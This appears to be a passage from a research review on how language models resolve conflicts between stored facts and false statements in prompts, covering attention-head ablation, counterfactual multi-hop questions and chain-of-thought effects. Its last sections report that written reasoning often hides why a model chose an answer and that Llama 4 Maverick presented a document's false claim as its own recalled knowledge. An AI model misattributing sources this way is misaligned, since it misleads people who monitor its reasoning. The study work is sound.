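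*Competition of Mechanisms* states that each model completes its prompts correctly when the false statement is absent. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. In many of the others, the stored fact may have been too weak to compete strongly with the false statement. The main findings held when they removed those prompts, but the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were far less specialised. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question clearly lowered the score of the stated answer, so some of that answer's original advantage probably came from the model's tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way.

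### Removing attention heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, divided the important attention heads into memory heads, which bring in the stored answer, and context heads, which bring in the answer stated in the prompt. They identified both kinds by replacing the output of one head at a time with its output from a prompt that had the relevant information blanked out. They then set the output of the heads that most opposed the desired answer to zero. On questions about capitals, removing context heads this way raised the average share of answers from memory in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

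The researchers chose the heads using only capitals, then tested them on other relations. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B as percentages.

| | From memory, before | From memory, after | From the prompt, before | From the prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Capitals, in a longer passage | 95.5 | 98.0 | 4.0 | 73.4 |
| Official languages | 18.8 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 99.9 |
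| Countries | 52.9 | 76.9 | 46.8 | 94.7 |
| Continents | 30.9 | 90.5 | 69.1 | 99.4 |

These heads are much less tied to one subject than the head in Pythia-1.4b. The effect of removing them still varies, especially when the aim is to make the model use its memory. Instructions in the prompt were less reliable than removing heads. When the prompt told Llama 2 to answer questions about capitals from memory, the share of answers from memory fell from 46.3% to 36.0%.

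In another test, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true statement about a country's capital followed by a false one. It chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. By blocking attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that the model was now copying the capital from the true statement instead of retrieving it from the country's name. An answer that matches a stored fact therefore doesn't necessarily come from recall, though the stored fact may have influenced which statement the model copied.

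Attention heads may not divide cleanly into memory heads and context heads. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the two roles overlap. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) describe that paper as showing that heads can switch roles after a slight change to the conflict.

How much a model relies on memory rather than the prompt also depends heavily on the prompt's wording and length. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models and found that larger models generally relied more on memory, as in the 2023 study. But rewording the question changed how often a single model gave the stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. A longer passage supporting the false claim made every model more likely to follow the claim, whereas in the table above, a longer passage made Llama 2 rely almost entirely on memory. The wording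 of the passages may explain the difference, and Llama 2 was not among the 31 models.

Unrelated text also affected the results. When the researchers put about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text made some Qwen3 and Ministral models follow the statement less often, by as much as 28 and 39 percentage points respectively. The sentence about Carl Sagan is much shorter, but it may not be neutral. In the *Middlemarch* experiment, Llama 2's first-hop score was high after an unrelated sentence, even though the prompt contained no contradiction.

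### Conflicts in multi-hop questions

When a prompt contradicts a single stored fact, the model can either recall the fact or copy the prompt's version. In a two-hop question, a model that accepts the false statement usually has to combine it with another fact it recalls. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this with chains of cause and effect. For example, the prompt might state that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then ask whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The model has to accept the unlikely premise and combine it with what it knows about deserts.

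When the premise agreed with common knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in thinking mode answered 90 to 100% of these yes-or-no questions correctly. When it contradicted common knowledge, both fell to around 50%, the score expected from guessing. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't help, and training it on 160 worked examples helped only slightly.

If memory always pointed to the wrong answer, a model that relied on it every time would score close to zero, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the models simply fell back on memory. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as swinging between stored facts and those stated in the prompt. The questions may also have been unclear. They ask whether one event "logically" causes another, and a model could reasonably keep its ordinary beliefs about rain alongside the premise. Contradiction isn't the only source of difficulty, since accuracy was only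 60 to 75% even when the premise was new but didn't contradict a stored fact, such as rain causing a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables.

The same study compared conflicts at the two hops, but in a small transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. After the model had learned to combine facts, the researchers trained it further on questions with a false premise. In ordinary language, a first-hop conflict would be "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" A second-hop conflict would be "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" In a third group, the premise was irrelevant to the answer.

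The model soon did well on second-hop conflicts because it had learned to repeat the final name in the premise. That name is always the correct answer to these questions, so the model didn't need to work out that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Repeating the name doesn't work for a first-hop conflict, where the model has to recall a stored fact about Spain. On this evidence, first-hop conflicts are harder, but the model did worst on questions where it should have ignored the premise. It never became good at those, although they made up a third of the training examples.

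When the original training included questions with false premises, accuracy rose to nearly 100% even on the hardest group. The architecture can evidently learn when to override a stored fact, but the later training didn't teach it this.

This comparison doesn't settle which conflict does more harm in a large pretrained model. The small transformer had been trained to follow false premises, and its main error was copying too much. The *Middlemarch* prompts would make a good test, because an answer of "London", "Paris" or "Atlanta" would show which facts the model used. A newer benchmark, *CRiT-QA* (2026), replaces the whole chain of facts and its supporting text. It tests whether a model can follow a false chain, but if the prompt supplies every fact, the model doesn't have to combine a stated fact with a stored one.

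### Whether reasoning favours the prompt or memory

CoT could strengthen either the false answer in the prompt or the true one the model has stored, depending on which facts the model writes down. In the second-hop conflict, if the model writes "The author is George Eliot", it can match that name with the false statement about Atlanta, which would help it follow the prompt. But if it also writes that George Eliot died in London, the text would contain both the true and false statements, and GPT-2 XL nearly always copied the true one in that situation.

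*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models on 200 single-hop questions, giving them documents with false answers and instructions that ranged from using only the document to relying on their own knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the document 286 times with thinking mode off and 298 times with it on, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 284 times with thinking mode off and 262 times with it on. Each figure is out of roughly 600 responses, so thinking had no large or consistent effect. However, the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning even with thinking mode off, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without any written reasoning.

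Training a model to reason may also change how often it gives the stored answer when the prompt contradicts it. Among the Ministral models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the reasoning versions gave the stored answer 5 points less often than the base models on average, while the instruction-tuned versions gave it 21 points more often. The standard test allowed only ten tokens per answer, which left almost no room for reasoning, so these differences probably reflect the training rather than anything the models wrote.

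Following the prompt is sometimes a mistake. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicting passages reduced accuracy even when the task required only stored knowledge, because models kept using the passage after being told not to. More plausible passages reduced accuracy further. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a fall in GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on such tasks when the prompt contained a plausible false passage. In the rain experiment, by contrast, models often failed to use a premise they were supposed to accept. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, notes the same disagreement across the literature, with some studies finding that models rely too much on memory and others that they mostly follow the text.

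In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models that handle both images and text as the models wrote long chains of reasoning. Signs of conflict between sources were concentrated in the middle and later layers. Strengthening a model's reliance on the source it already favoured was much easier than making it use the other one, so the starting preference seems to matter even when the model reasons at length.

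### What the written steps reveal

A model's written reasoning does not always show why it chose one answer over another. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases where the same model accepted a false document under one instruction and rejected it under another. In one, the document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude partly accepted this under the first instruction and rejected it under the second, but its reasoning listed the same three facts about Seki both times.

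Across the 71 pairs, the two pieces of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the argument a model writes is the wrong thing to monitor. However, the method makes high similarity more likely because, before comparing the texts, it removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", the phrases most likely to show which source the model relied on. The similarity measure also compares overall meaning, so a single decisive sentence in a long passage may hardly affect it. The result does show that the facts a model recites are a poor guide to which answer it will give.

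The models' confidence ratings and hidden thinking were somewhat more informative. On obscure questions, models that rated their confidence lower were more likely to follow the document. But the ratings correlated only weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the fact beforehand, explaining about 2% of the variation. Gemini's hidden thinking differed more between opposite answers than the reasoning it showed to the user did, but this result is based on 13 pairs.

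*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested a related problem by giving models an earlier reasoning trace and newer evidence that contradicted it. How much a model's answer depended on the trace didn't predict how the model would respond to the conflict. Someone monitoring a model therefore can't assume that it will correct its written reasoning when the facts change, even if they have established that it uses that reasoning.

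A model can also credit a claim to the wrong source in its written reasoning. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, an automatic check flagged 3.6% to 15.2% of the answers that followed the document, depending on the model, for presenting the document's false claim as the model's own knowledge. About 40% of the flags were mistaken, so the true rates are lower. In one correctly flagged answer, the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. The village doesn't exist, but a reader who saw only the reasoning would think the model had recalled it.
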